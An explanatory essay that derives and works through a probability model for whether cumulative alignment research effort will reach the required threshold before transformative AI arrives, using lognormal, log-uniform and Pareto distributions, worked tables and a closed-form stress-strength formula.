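# Calculating the probability that enough alignment research is done before transformative AI arrives

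## The question and the three quantities it needs

AI alignment research tries to bring AI systems into line with human preferences, goals and values, as Quanta Magazine puts it. The harder part concerns systems so capable that people no longer understand what they do on many tasks. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that this part remains unsolved. Transformative AI is, roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Researchers need to know how to align it before it arrives, but nobody knows when that will be. The question is whether they will do enough alignment work in time.

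People close to the problem give conflicting answers. In June 2026, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the start-up Timaeus founded a nonprofit called Sequent because "alignment is not on track", according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 461*. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) is milder, arguing that models become better aligned as they become more capable, but too slowly to keep up with the rising stakes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that the researcher Paul Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. By contrast, Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) describes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit a safety job because he expects current strategies to be enough. In the same article, Leike says that "just because a problem is solvable, this doesn’t mean it’s solved."

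These are all judgements about how much work remains and how much time there is to do it, but none includes a probability that the work will be finished in time. Calculating that probability requires three quantities: the total effort alignment requires, the effort researchers will have put in by each future date, and the date transformative AI arrives.

### Why two best guesses do not make a probability

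In *How hard a problem is alignment*, the alignment researcher Roger Dearnaley (2026) does a simple version of this calculation. He estimates that people have put very roughly 10,000 person-years into the field since 2001, and his gut feeling is that the job is about 10% done, which implies a total requirement of about 100,000 person-years. He takes the field to be growing by about 20% a year. At that rate the cumulative total would reach about 25,000 person-years in five years, which he concludes is not enough.

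If both guesses are exactly right, he is correct. But suppose two people accept 100,000 as their best guess and differ in how sure they are. The first would be astonished if the true figure lay outside the range from 80,000 to 120,000, so for this person the probability of finishing with 25,000 is close to zero. The second thinks the true figure could easily be ten times lower or ten times higher. This person gives a fair amount of probability to figures below 25,000, and in all of those cases the field finishes in time. The two people agree on both numbers but should still give different probabilities of finishing, because a best guess leaves out how widely the other possibilities spread.

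The 25,000 figure has the same defect, since it applies only to a deadline exactly five years away. Dearnaley assumes something between five and 20 years, uses five for a rough calculation and invites readers to substitute their own number. He writes that the outlook is a lot worse with two years, but that "we might actually be OK" with ten years, a problem on the easy side and much faster growth of the field. A probability has to account for all these deadlines, each weighted by how likely it is.

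Combining the best guess for each input also does not reliably give the best guess for the result. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models AI progress using many uncertain inputs. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) notes that setting every input to its middle value sometimes gives a significantly different arrival date from the middle result of many runs with randomly drawn inputs.

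### What counts as solved, as transformative and as a year of work

Estimating how much work alignment requires depends on where the work ends. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (Carlsmith, 2025) addresses that question for full superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The first two conditions listed in Carlsmith's earlier notes of the same title are that people have avoided a bad form of AI takeover and that they have built the dangerous kind of superintelligent system. The second condition matters because people could also avoid a takeover by never building such a system, which would leave the problem unsolved. Dearnaley uses a rougher endpoint that is better suited to measuring effort, which is getting past most of the risk of extinction or mass suffering from early superintelligence. Here, "required effort" means the effort needed to reach Dearnaley's endpoint.

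The term "transformative AI" comes from the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that sets off a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that definition leaves much to judgement, he added a more detailed one, which a system can meet in any of three ways. It could do everything that human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It could perform, at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016. Or it could be an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the transition itself. Karnofsky meant the term to be looser than "artificial general intelligence", which usually refers to a machine that can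 do any intellectual task a human can, so a system that greatly sped up science but could do little else would still count as transformative.

Even so, the definition is hard to apply. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares several versions and finds it far from obvious what a change comparable to the industrial revolution would look like. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser concedes that most readers of the foundation's definition misunderstand it.

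The philosopher Toby Ord's definition fits the present question more closely. In *Broad timelines*, Ord (2026) places the threshold at AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. This is also vague, as a reader complained in the comments. Ord replied that he wants to forecast the date by which people need to have solved alignment, and that a more precise milestone would only add a step, because he would then have to forecast how the milestone relates to that date.

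The extra step is easy to overlook because published forecasts often sound as if they predict the same event. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast the "Automated Coder", an AI that codes so well that the top AI developer would give up its human programmers before it gave up using AI to write code. Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast the "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They expect it in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. Neither milestone is the one Ord describes, so anyone who uses either date for the arrival of transformative AI is assuming that it arrives at the same time as that milestone.

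Dearnaley measures effort in researcher-years. One researcher-year is a full-time researcher working for one year, or the equivalent in part-time or AI work. He includes universities, companies, government institutes and independent researchers, and counts anyone who spends more than a quarter of their time on safety as the matching fraction of a researcher. He estimates that the work so far amounts to between 3,600 and 27,000 researcher-years, and the 10,000 figure is the geometric mean of that range. He imagines a data centre full of reasonably trustworthy AI researchers adding millions of researcher-years within a few years, while people still do the planning and checking.

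A researcher-year does not always produce the same amount of progress. One of Dearnaley's readers objected that a year of research in the 2020s achieves far more than a year in the 1800s. Dearnaley replied that his guess of 10% rests almost wholly on the last five years or so, so it already reflects the modern pace. A deeper worry is that adding people doesn't help with some problems. P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve, may need only 6,000 to 60,000 person-years by Dearnaley's very loose estimate, about the same range as steam-engine safety. It has stayed open for 55 years because few people can do the work and nobody knows which new idea it needs. If alignment is like that, counting researcher-years will overstate how much extra staff would help.

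### The threshold model

The calculation also needs a rule that connects effort with success. The simplest comes from *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) by Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It gives each problem a critical threshold D. The problem is completely solved once people have spent D resources on it, "and not at all before that". A graph of success against effort is therefore a step from zero to one at D.

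Nobody knows where the step is, so the chance that the problem is solved rises over a range of effort levels. Suppose someone considers only four values of D possible, all equally likely: 20,000, 50,000, 200,000 and 1,000,000 researcher-years. The chance is zero after 10,000 researcher-years, then jumps to 25% at 20,000, 50% at 50,000, 75% at 200,000 and 100% at 1,000,000. With forty equally likely values, each jump is a tenth as high, and with a continuous range the jumps merge into a smooth curve. The curve gives the chance a person should assign beforehand, but the problem itself is still solved all at once, when effort reaches D. In this model, "10% done" means that people have spent a tenth of the required effort and the problem is still entirely unsolved.

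Cotton-Barratt considered problems that people need to solve only once and cannot easily compare with others of known size, such as developing fusion power or writing down a concrete description of human values. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but anyone can estimate the cost. Breaking a problem like fusion into parts does not make it much easier to estimate, since one part may contain nearly all the difficulty.

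Cotton-Barratt called the models in this series "quite crude but easy to work with", and acknowledged that the threshold leaves out differences in the quality of resources and in researchers' luck. He believed that allowing for these would change the expectations little. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, models luck by having success arrive at random while someone works on a good approach, at a rate that depends on how hard the problem is. A failure may therefore mean a bad idea or a hard problem. The threshold model also assumes that a solution exists. A reader of the Global Priorities Project's cross-post of the essay asked how long one should practise a Harry Potter levitation spell before it works. Cotton-Barratt replied that one should do the calculation as if the task were possible, then multiply the value of the work by the probability that it is. The probability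 of finishing alignment should likewise be multiplied by the probability that alignment is possible. Another objection is that people may solve alignment piecemeal and never all at once, but this mostly affects how to use the result.

### Distributions, and a ruler for effort

We can picture a person's belief about D as a hundred pebbles laid along a ruler marked in researcher-years. Each pebble stands for 1% of the belief, and more pebbles lie where D seems more likely to be. This arrangement is a probability distribution. The number of pebbles at or below a mark gives the cumulative probability, the chance that D is no higher than that mark. In the threshold model, it is also the chance that this much effort is enough. The median is the mark where the count, starting from the low end, reaches fifty. The tails are the thinly scattered pebbles far out at either end, and the 80% range is what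 remains after setting aside the outermost ten pebbles on each side.

Ord uses the same vocabulary to show how much a single-number forecast leaves out. His example is a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, as of early 2026, of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but the cumulative probability by then was only 27%. The median was 2030, and the 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. The median alone leaves out both the chance that such AI arrives almost immediately and the long tail.

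For effort, the ruler's scale also matters. On a one-metre ruler with evenly spaced markings that ends at 1,000,000 researcher-years, 100,000 is ten centimetres from the start and 10,000 is one centimetre. Someone with a median of 100,000 would have to fit half their probability into the first ten centimetres. The effort needed may also exceed a million researcher-years. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) reproduces a graph by Chris Olah of Anthropic that shows opinions about the difficulty of AI safety as distributions, on a scale that includes "steam engine" and "Apollo". Dearnaley, using rough estimates from a language model, puts steam-engine safety at 15,000 to 30,000 person-years and the rocketry that led to the Moon landings at about 3.5 million. He thinks alignment probably falls between them. Hubinger thinks that little evidence so far rules out the Apollo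 end.

A logarithmic scale gives every tenfold increase the same length, so 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 are evenly spaced. It suits a quantity that people cannot estimate even to the nearest factor of ten, which is how Cotton-Barratt describes such problems. It is also convenient because effort that grows by a fixed percentage each year moves the same distance along it each year.

### The quantities and the base example

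The calculation uses four symbols. The last column of the table gives a set of example inputs, called the base example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Base example |
|---|---|---|
| D, required effort | Total researcher-years, counted from the start of the field, at which alignment would be solved | Lognormal with median 100,000 and 80% range 10,000 to 1,000,000 (log standard deviation 1.797), keeping only values above 10,000 |
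| C(t), cumulative effort | All alignment researcher-years spent up to t years from now | 10,000 × 1.2^t, so C(0) = 10,000 |
| T, arrival time | Years from now until transformative AI | 2, 5, 10 or 20 years, with probabilities 30%, 30%, 25% and 15% |
| P, completion probability | Probability that cumulative effort reaches D before transformative AI arrives | The result |

"Lognormal" means that the pebbles form a bell-shaped heap on the logarithmic ruler, and the log standard deviation measures the heap's width in natural logarithms. The field has already spent 10,000 researcher-years without solving alignment, so D cannot be below 10,000. Ten of the hundred pebbles lie below that mark and come off the ruler, and the other ninety now represent all of the probability. The median was 100,000 before this removal and is somewhat higher after it.

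D and T are also independent in the base example, so learning that transformative AI will come in two years would not change the estimate of how much work alignment takes. Only D and T are uncertain, because C(t) is a single known path.

The numbers are illustrative, not a forecast. The starting effort, growth rate and median match Dearnaley's rough figures, and the spread around the median is a round factor of ten in each direction. The four arrival dates for transformative AI stand in for a continuous range, and someone persuaded by the November 2026 forecast of Lifland and colleagues would put more weight on the earliest.

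## Deriving the formula and calculating a first answer

### From one arrival date to all of them

Suppose we knew that transformative AI would arrive in exactly five years. In the base example, cumulative effort would by then reach 10,000 × 1.2^5, or 24,883 researcher-years. The chance that the field finishes in time is therefore the probability that D, the amount of research required, is at most 24,883.

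Let F_D(x) be the probability that D, the amount of research effort needed, is at most x. If transformative AI arrives in t years, the effort completed by then is C(t), so the probability of finishing the research in time is F_D(C(t)).

Nobody knows t, so we repeat the calculation for every possible arrival date and average the results, weighting each date by its probability. With four possible dates, this means four multiplications and a sum. For a continuous range of dates, we divide the future into short intervals of length dt. The chance that T falls in the interval around t is f_T(t) dt, where f_T is the probability density of T (the height of its curve). Multiplying this by the chance of finishing by t, and adding up all the intervals from today onwards, gives the completion probability:

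P = ∫ F_D(C(t)) f_T(t) dt

The formula uses the same F_D for every date, which is correct only if D and T are independent. If someone thinks that AI arriving within two years would resemble today's models, and that such models are easier to align, they need a different distribution of D for the early dates.

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) use an integral of the same form to work out how fast philanthropists should spend their money. They multiply the probability that artificial general intelligence arrives at a given time by the probability that it goes well if it arrives then, and integrate the product over time. They model the probability that it goes well as an S-shaped function of "preparedness", which combines a stock of research with a stock of influence over AI developers.

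An S-shaped curve like this could describe a threshold whose position nobody knows, or a chance of success that really does rise gradually as people do more work. The integral is the same either way. But only the threshold interpretation lets us infer, from the fact that nobody has solved alignment yet, that D is at least as large as the amount of work already done.

### Conditioning on the problem being unsolved

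Removing the pebbles below 10,000 and rescaling the rest is Cotton-Barratt's rule from the Global Priorities Project essay. In the formula, this means replacing F_D(C(t)) with

(F_D(C(t)) − F_D(C(0))) / (1 − F_D(C(0)))

The numerator is the chance that D lies between the effort spent so far and the effort reached by t. The denominator is the chance that D lies above the effort spent so far. In the base example, effort reaches 14,400 researcher-years in two years, and about 14 of the original hundred pebbles lie at or below that point. Ten of those have already come off the ruler, leaving about four out of ninety, so the chance of finishing within two years is a little over 4%.

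Cotton-Barratt says this rule holds only if people would have recognised success had they achieved it. That may not be true of alignment, because researchers might already have a method that would work on superintelligent systems and be unable to confirm it. In that case, some values of D below 10,000 would still be possible.

He also points out that we often know more than that past efforts have failed. Nobody thinks spending another $100 on fusion today will produce a working reactor today, because the remaining obstacles are obvious. The base example ignores this kind of knowledge and gives about a 2% chance that researchers will finish alignment within the next year. Someone who finds that absurdly high should cut the distribution further to the right. For example, if we were sure that the next two years of work would not be enough, we would cut it at 14,400 instead of 10,000, and the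 final answer would fall from 25% to 21%.

### The base example in four rows

For each arrival date, we need the effort reached by then and the share of D's distribution that lies below it. For the two-year date, the effort is 14,400 and D's median is 100,000. The natural logarithm of 14,400/100,000 is −1.938. Dividing by the log standard deviation of 1.797 gives −1.08, so 14,400 is 1.08 standard deviations below the median on a log scale. In a standard normal table, the probability below that point is 14.0%. The spreadsheet formula LOGNORM.DIST(14400, LN(100000), 1.797, TRUE) gives the same number. Conditioning then reduces 14.0% to 4.5%.

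| Arrival time T | Probability | Effort reached (researcher-years) | Chance that D is lower, before conditioning | Chance of finishing, after conditioning | Contribution to P (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 30% | 14,400 | 14.0% | 4.5% | 1.3 |
| 5 years | 30% | 24,883 | 21.9% | 13.3% | 4.0 |
| 10 years | 25% | 61,917 | 39.5% | 32.8% | 8.2 |
| 20 years | 15% | 383,376 | 77.3% | 74.8% | 11.2 |

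The contributions add up to 24.7, so the completion probability is about 25%. Without conditioning, it would be 32%, and the extra seven percentage points would all come from values of D that the field has already passed.

The 20-year date has only a 15% probability but contributes 45% of P. The two earliest dates have a combined probability of 60% and contribute about a fifth. Most of P in the base example therefore comes from the possibility that transformative AI arrives late. Moving ten percentage points of probability from the 20-year date to the two-year date would lower P from 25% to about 18%.

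Late dates matter so much because they allow far more work as well as more time. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) combines the same two uncertainties, about how hard AI safety is and when people will need it. It compares AI that arrives within two decades with AI that arrives in the following five decades. In five estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, the later problem receives between 1.4 and 30 times as much total work as the earlier one, with a median of ten. In the base example, the field has done about 27 times as much work by the 20-year date as by the two-year date, with both totals including the 10,000 researcher-years already done.

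### The same calculation as a race

We can also compare the date the field finishes with the date transformative AI arrives. Let S be the solution date, the number of years from now at which cumulative effort reaches D, so that C(S) = D. Cumulative effort never falls, so it has reached D by the time AI arrives if and only if S comes before T. The completion probability is therefore the chance that S comes before T.

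To get S from D, we need to know when total effort will reach a given level. In a follow-up essay, Cotton-Barratt calculates this for a field that grows at a constant rate. Total effort reaches level y after log(y/z)/log(1 + f) years, where z is the effort so far and f is the annual growth rate. At 20% growth, effort rises from 10,000 researcher-years to 100,000 after 12.6 years and 1,000,000 after 25.3 years. At that rate, a problem ten times harder always takes 12.6 years longer.

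After conditioning, the median of D in the base example is about 125,000 researcher-years, which the field reaches in 13.9 years. The 80% range for the solution date is about 4 to 26 years.

The race also lets us do the sum in the other order, by fixing the solution date and asking how likely AI is to arrive later:

- With probability 4.5% the field finishes within two years, ahead of every possible arrival date.
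- With probability 8.8% it finishes between two and five years from now. It is then in time unless AI arrives at two years, a 70% chance.
- With probability 19.5% it finishes between five and ten years from now, and has a 40% chance of being in time.
- With probability 42.0% it finishes between ten and 20 years from now, and only the 20-year date is late enough, a 15% chance.
- With the remaining 25.3% it finishes after 20 years, which is too late in every case.

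Multiplying and adding gives 24.7% again. This is a useful check on the table, because the same mistake is unlikely to appear in both versions.

The race form is convenient for people who already have an opinion about when alignment will be solved, since they can enter it directly as S and skip D and C(t). But that opinion combines a belief about how hard the problem is with a belief about how fast the field will grow. If a large new funder appears, D stays the same but every solution date moves earlier, so someone who entered S directly has to estimate it again from scratch.

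Both versions need a point at which safety research counts as finished. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models AI safety without one. In its model, research builds up knowledge at a rate nobody knows in advance, and catastrophe has a hazard rate (roughly, the chance of disaster per month). Part of the hazard comes from simply operating a capable model, so that part accumulates with the time spent at each level of capability. If the total hazard over the whole period is H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Research can reduce the danger without ever being finished, so there is no date S to compare with T. For someone who thinks safety works this way, the 25% is the chance of reaching a certain amount of research, and the danger needs a separate calculation.

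### Stress and strength

Engineers have done this calculation for decades. A mechanical part's strength and the stress it will face are both uncertain, and the part survives if its strength is greater than the stress. *The Stress-Strength Model And Its Generalizations* names Birnbaum, in 1956, as perhaps one of the first researchers to treat the problem this way. According to *A Generalized Notion of Completeness and Its Application* (2025), the model is now widely used in reliability engineering, statistics and clinical trials. For alignment, strength becomes the effort reached when AI arrives, and stress becomes the effort required.

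*Interference Theory for Stress and Strength*, a set of Auburn University course notes, follows the same steps as the derivation above. It fixes the stress near one value, finds the chance that the strength exceeds it, and averages over all values of the stress. It also gives the version that fixes the strength first, and recommends whichever makes the integral easier.

One of the Auburn examples shows that ignoring one uncertainty can change the answer far more than ignoring another. A component's strength follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 megapascals and a standard deviation of 10. The stress on it has a mean of 50 but varies far more, following an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and very large ones occasionally occur. The component survives with probability 86.2%, so it fails about one time in seven. If we treat the strength as exactly 100, the survival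 probability is almost the same, at 86.5%. If we instead treat the stress as exactly 50, it rises to 99.99997%.

Engineers have also studied how far to trust the result when the assumed distributions are slightly wrong. In *Uncertainties in Obtaining High Reliability from Stress-Strength Models*, Neal, Matthews and Vangel considered a part that fails once in a million uses. When they supposed that 1% of parts came from a population with a much wider spread of strengths, a change almost invisible on a graph, failures rose to 1,011 per million. For a part with 95% reliability, a similar change affecting 5% of parts made no difference, and they judged the method quite effective for reliabilities between 50% and 95%.

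The base example gives a 75% chance that the field does not finish in time. If we count that as the "reliability", it is well within their range, so small errors in the tails should not change the answer much. A badly wrong median could still change it a lot. A claim of a 99.9% chance of finishing in time would depend on the far tail of D, where nobody has any data.

### What the shortcuts give

A simpler calculation would replace one or both distributions with a single typical value, such as the median or mean. In the base example, the median of T is five years, because the chance of arrival is 30% by year two and 60% by year five. The mean is 7.6 years.

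| What goes into the calculation | Answer |
|---|---|
| Median D and median T | Not finished |
| Full distribution of D, median T (5 years) | 13% |
| Full distribution of D, mean T (7.6 years) | 23% |
| Full distribution of D, mean effort at arrival (84,771 researcher-years) | 40% |
| Full distributions of D and T | 25% |

Dearnaley's rough calculation uses the medians of D and T, so it can only give a yes or no answer. Using the full distribution of D with the median of T gives a probability, but it ignores the 40% chance that AI takes 10 or 20 years, and most of P comes from those two cases.

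Using the mean of T gives the wrong answer, even though the mean takes the late dates into account. When a function is not a straight line, its average value over uncertain inputs differs from its value at the average input. *The Flaw of Averages Trifecta* (Savage, 2026) gives this general rule, known as Jensen's inequality.

To see why, suppose that AI is equally likely to arrive in two years or in ten. The average date is six years away, and the chance of finishing the research by then is 16.7%. If AI comes four years later, the chance rises by about 16 percentage points, to 32.8%. If it comes four years earlier, the chance falls by only 12 points, to 4.5%. The gain is larger than the loss, so the average of the two chances is 18.6%, higher than the chance at the average date.

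This happens because the chance of finishing rises faster and faster at first. In the base example, it does so until year 12.6, when effort passes 100,000, and then the curve flattens because a probability cannot exceed 100%. The 20-year date lies on the flatter part, which offsets some of the error and brings 23% close to 25%.

This shortcut is unreliable. Suppose instead that transformative AI has about a 94% chance of arriving in two years and otherwise takes a century. The mean is still 7.6 years, so the shortcut still gives 23%, but the correct answer is 10%. If there is any chance that transformative AI never arrives, T has no finite mean.

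Averaging the effort instead of the date produces an error in the opposite direction. The mean effort at arrival is 84,771 researcher-years, but only the 20-year date provides more effort than that, and it contributes about two-thirds of the mean. Going from 14,400 to 84,771 researcher-years greatly improves the chance of finishing, while going from there to 383,376 helps much less per researcher-year. Because additional effort helps less and less, the chance of finishing calculated at the mean effort is higher than the average chance across the dates. Savage (2009) warns in *The Flaw of Averages* that plugging in averages sometimes overestimates the average outcome and sometimes underestimates it, and here the same inputs produce both errors, depending on whether we average the effort or the date.

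### A closed form

For some distributions of D and T, we can solve the integral exactly. The result is less flexible than the table, but it shows how the inputs trade off.

Suppose D is lognormal, so ln D follows a bell curve with mean μ_D and standard deviation σ_D, and T follows a bell curve with mean μ_T and standard deviation σ_T. Suppose also that cumulative effort grows at a constant log rate g, so ln C(t) = ln C(0) + gt. For 20% annual growth, g is ln 1.2, or about 0.182. The derivation leaves out the conditioning for now.

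The field finishes in time if ln D is no larger than ln C(0) + gT. Moving the uncertain quantities to one side, the condition becomes

ln D − gT ≤ ln C(0)

The left side is the difference between two independent quantities that each follow a bell curve, so it follows a bell curve too. Its mean is μ_D − gμ_T. Its variance (the square of the standard deviation) is σ_D² + g²σ_T², because the variances of independent quantities add even when we subtract one quantity from the other. We then measure how far ln C(0) lies from the mean, in standard deviations:

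P = Φ((ln C(0) + gμ_T − μ_D) / √(σ_D² + g²σ_T²))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean, so Φ(0) is 50%. Auburn University gives the same formula for a part whose stress and strength are both lognormal. The formula applies because effort at arrival is lognormal when T follows a bell curve and effort grows at a constant rate.

The numerator measures how far ahead or behind the field is in the central case. Moving the mean arrival date back by a year increases the numerator by 0.182, the same amount as cutting the median required effort by a sixth. Halving the median required effort has the same effect as a delay of 3.8 years.

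The denominator combines the uncertainty about timelines with the uncertainty about difficulty. The formula multiplies the standard deviation of T by g, which is 0.182 per year, and leaves the standard deviation of ln D unchanged. It then squares both terms and adds them. In the base example, T has a standard deviation of about six years, which contributes 1.09, and difficulty contributes 1.797, so difficulty accounts for 73% of the combined variance. The two would matter equally if the standard deviation of T were 9.9 years.

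With the mean and standard deviation from the base example, the closed form gives a probability of 33%, compared with 32% for the four dates before conditioning. Removing all uncertainty about T lowers the probability to 30%, and removing all uncertainty about D instead lowers it to 20%. Uncertainty raises the probability here because the field is behind in the central case, so wider distributions increase the chance that enough research is done in time. If the field were ahead, more uncertainty would lower the probability.

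The agreement between 33% and 32% is partly luck. A bell curve with a mean of 7.6 years and a standard deviation of 6 years puts about 10% of its probability on dates that have already passed. Removing those dates, rescaling the rest and conditioning on the problem being unsolved gives about 29%, compared with 25% from the table. The closed form is therefore more useful for seeing which inputs matter than for computing a final number.

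The effect of timeline uncertainty also depends on the growth rate, because a few years either way change the total amount of work much more in a fast-growing field. If cumulative effort grew by 50% a year, g would be 0.405 and the same six years of uncertainty would contribute 2.4, more than the uncertainty about difficulty.

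## Choosing a distribution for the effort required

To use the formula, we have to choose both a centre and a shape for the distribution of D. The centre affects P most. In the base example, the median of D is 100,000 researcher-years and P is 25%. If we change only the median, P rises to 37% at 30,000 researcher-years and falls to 6% at 1,000,000.

### Past projects as a guide to the median

Nobody can measure D in advance, but we can look at how much work other hard projects took. In March 2026, Dearnaley had a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, research several such projects and produce Fermi estimates, which multiply rough guesses for quantities nobody recorded.

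| Project | What the estimate includes | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety, about 1700 to 1900 | Only people who worked mainly on safety | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry, 1903 to the end of Apollo | All rocketry that led to the Moon landings | 3.3–3.7 million |
| P versus NP, until someone solves it | Work so far, scaled up by a guess at how much remains | 6,000–60,000 |

These figures are weak evidence. The largest item in the model's steam-engine estimate is 10,000 to 20,000 person-years for boiler inspectors, based on 500 to 1,500 inspectors over 45 years. Those numbers multiply to between 22,500 and 67,500 person-years, so either the estimate includes far fewer inspectors in the early decades or it contains a mistake. For P versus NP, the model's estimate was 3,000 to 6,000 person-years so far, and Dearnaley then chose the fraction of the work completed "very arbitrarily".

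Estimates also differ between models. When Dearnaley asked how many person-years of work had gone into AI safety to date, one estimate from Opus was 5,300 to 8,700 and one from ChatGPT was 12,000 to 26,000. He found no clear reason for the gap.

The choice of endpoint can matter even more. NASA's programmes account for about 3.2 to 3.6 million of the person-years in the rocketry estimate, and everything before them for only about 100,000. Comparing alignment with building a ballistic missile therefore gives a figure about 30 times smaller than comparing it with landing on the Moon. The steam-engine estimate also leaves out the work of making engines powerful, while the rocketry estimate includes everything. Engineers could improve boilers by studying the ones that exploded, but it may not be possible to learn from failures this way with a superintelligent system.

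Dearnaley asked what each comparison field looked like after about 10,000 person-years of work. Steam-engine safety reached that point in the 1880s, when it was nearly finished. Rocketry reached it around 1950, when Wernher von Braun's team in the United States had test-fired most of its captured V-2s and was starting to design a better rocket. He judges that alignment is less advanced than steam-engine safety was at that point and somewhat more advanced than rocketry was. That puts D between about 20,000 and 3.5 million, with a midpoint of about 270,000 on a logarithmic scale.

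| Median of D before conditioning (researcher-years) | P |
|---|---|
| 21,000 (middle of the steam-engine estimate) | 41% |
| 30,000 | 37% |
| 100,000 (base example) | 25% |
| 270,000 (midway between steam engines and Apollo) | 15% |
| 1,000,000 | 6% |
| 3,500,000 (rocketry through Apollo) | 2% |

Even with the steam-engine median, P is below one half, because the base example gives a 60% chance that transformative AI arrives within five years. The base example's median of 100,000 comes from Dearnaley's gut feeling about how much of the work is done, and it is more optimistic than the midpoint of his two comparisons.

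A better-grounded median would draw on more than three projects. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) estimated how long artificial general intelligence would take by using four reference classes (groups of comparable cases), including famous mathematical conjectures and ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He considered each argument "fairly weak", but hoped that several together would narrow the range. Nobody has assembled a comparable set of cases for alignment, measured in researcher-years.

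### Lognormal: a bell curve on the logarithmic ruler

With median m and log standard deviation σ, the lognormal distribution gives

F_D(x) = Φ(ln(x/m)/σ)

The usual justification is that a project's total effort is the product of many uncertain factors, such as the number of subproblems, the work each one takes and the number of failed attempts per success. The logarithm of a product is a sum, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve. Cotton-Barratt reaches a similar distribution without assuming any formula. If we cannot estimate D to the nearest factor of ten, our probability distribution for it on a logarithmic scale should be smooth and fairly wide, with a single peak unless we have distinct ideas about how people might solve the problem.

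He suggests that a distribution is "fairly wide" if no tenfold range of difficulty holds more than 30% of the probability, though he allows a stricter or looser limit. The base example fails this test because, before conditioning, it puts 48% of the probability between about 32,000 and 316,000 researcher-years. To pass, it would need a log standard deviation of about 3.0, which gives an 80% range from about 2,200 to 4.6 million researcher-years.

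That much extra width lowers P only from 25% to 21%. P falls because a wider curve puts more probability below 10,000, where conditioning removes it, and the median of what remains rises from 125,000 to about 230,000. This outweighs the benefit that more uncertainty usually brings to a field that is behind. P stays at 24% or 25% for any log standard deviation between 1 and 2. Only a very narrow curve changes P much, to 19% at a log standard deviation of 0.5.

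If effort grows by a fixed percentage each year, a lognormal distribution for the effort required implies a normal distribution for the solution date. In the base example, the normal distribution is centred 12.6 years from now and has a standard deviation of 9.9 years, with the part before today cut off.

The lognormal's weakness is its upper tail. Davidson rejects a bell curve over the date of artificial general intelligence because it implies that, after a long enough wait, each further year of failure makes success the next year more likely. He accepts a lognormal over researcher-years only if there is some endpoint by which the work will probably be finished. If alignment were still unsolved after 10 million researcher-years, the base example's lognormal would give a 69% chance that doubling the total would solve it, compared with 9% for a doubling today. Most people would instead conclude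 that they had badly misjudged the problem. This weakness hardly affects P in the base example, because effort never exceeds 383,376 researcher-years by the last arrival date.

### Log-uniform: an equal chance every year

Cotton-Barratt's simpler alternative replaces the bell curve with a flat box. He estimates the lowest plausible difficulty x and the highest plausible difficulty y, and treats every equal stretch of the logarithmic scale between them as equally likely. The chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is then

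log(z/x)/log(y/x)

Each doubling of effort inside the box adds the same probability. Cotton-Barratt calls the box crude, but in his example it is never off by much more than a factor of two over the central range.

The lower bound stops mattering once the field has passed it. Conditioning on failure cuts off everything below C(0), so a box that started at 1,000 researcher-years and one that started at 10,000 now give the same answer. With C(t) = C(0)e^(gt), the chance of finishing within t years becomes

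ln(C(t)/C(0))/ln(y/C(0)) = gt/ln(y/C(0))

which is a straight line in t. For a box from 10,000 to 1,000,000, every calendar year carries the same 4.0% probability until the box runs out after 25.3 years.

A straight line also makes P easy to calculate. For a log-uniform D, using the mean arrival date gives the exact answer, which it did not for the lognormal, provided that no possible arrival date falls beyond the end of the box. In the base example, the mean of T is 7.6 years, so P is 7.6 times 3.96%, or 30%.

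The result depends heavily on the upper bound, y. Raising it from 1 million to 10 million lowers P from 30% to 20%, even though the field would not reach either figure by the last arrival date. This is because the same total probability is spread over a wider range, leaving less for the lower values. Davidson therefore recommends uniform distributions only when we know an endpoint, since an arbitrary endpoint makes the chance per year arbitrary too. Cotton-Barratt's example of a known endpoint is the effort required by a slow, repetitive method that everyone knows would work eventually. Nobody knows such a method for alignment, so the 1 million in this box is a guess.

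### Pareto: starting from ignorance

Suppose we know nothing about the difficulty of a problem, not even its rough scale. Our belief should then have the same shape whether we count effort in researcher-years or researcher-days. Only a power law has this property, with a density at x proportional to 1/x^(1+α). If we cut it off at the effort spent so far, z, and rescale the rest, we get a Pareto distribution:

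P(D > x) = (z/x)^α

A smaller α makes the tail heavier, so very large values of D are more likely. When α is zero, the curve is a flat line on the logarithmic scale with no upper end. The area under it is infinite, so the log-uniform distribution needs bounds.

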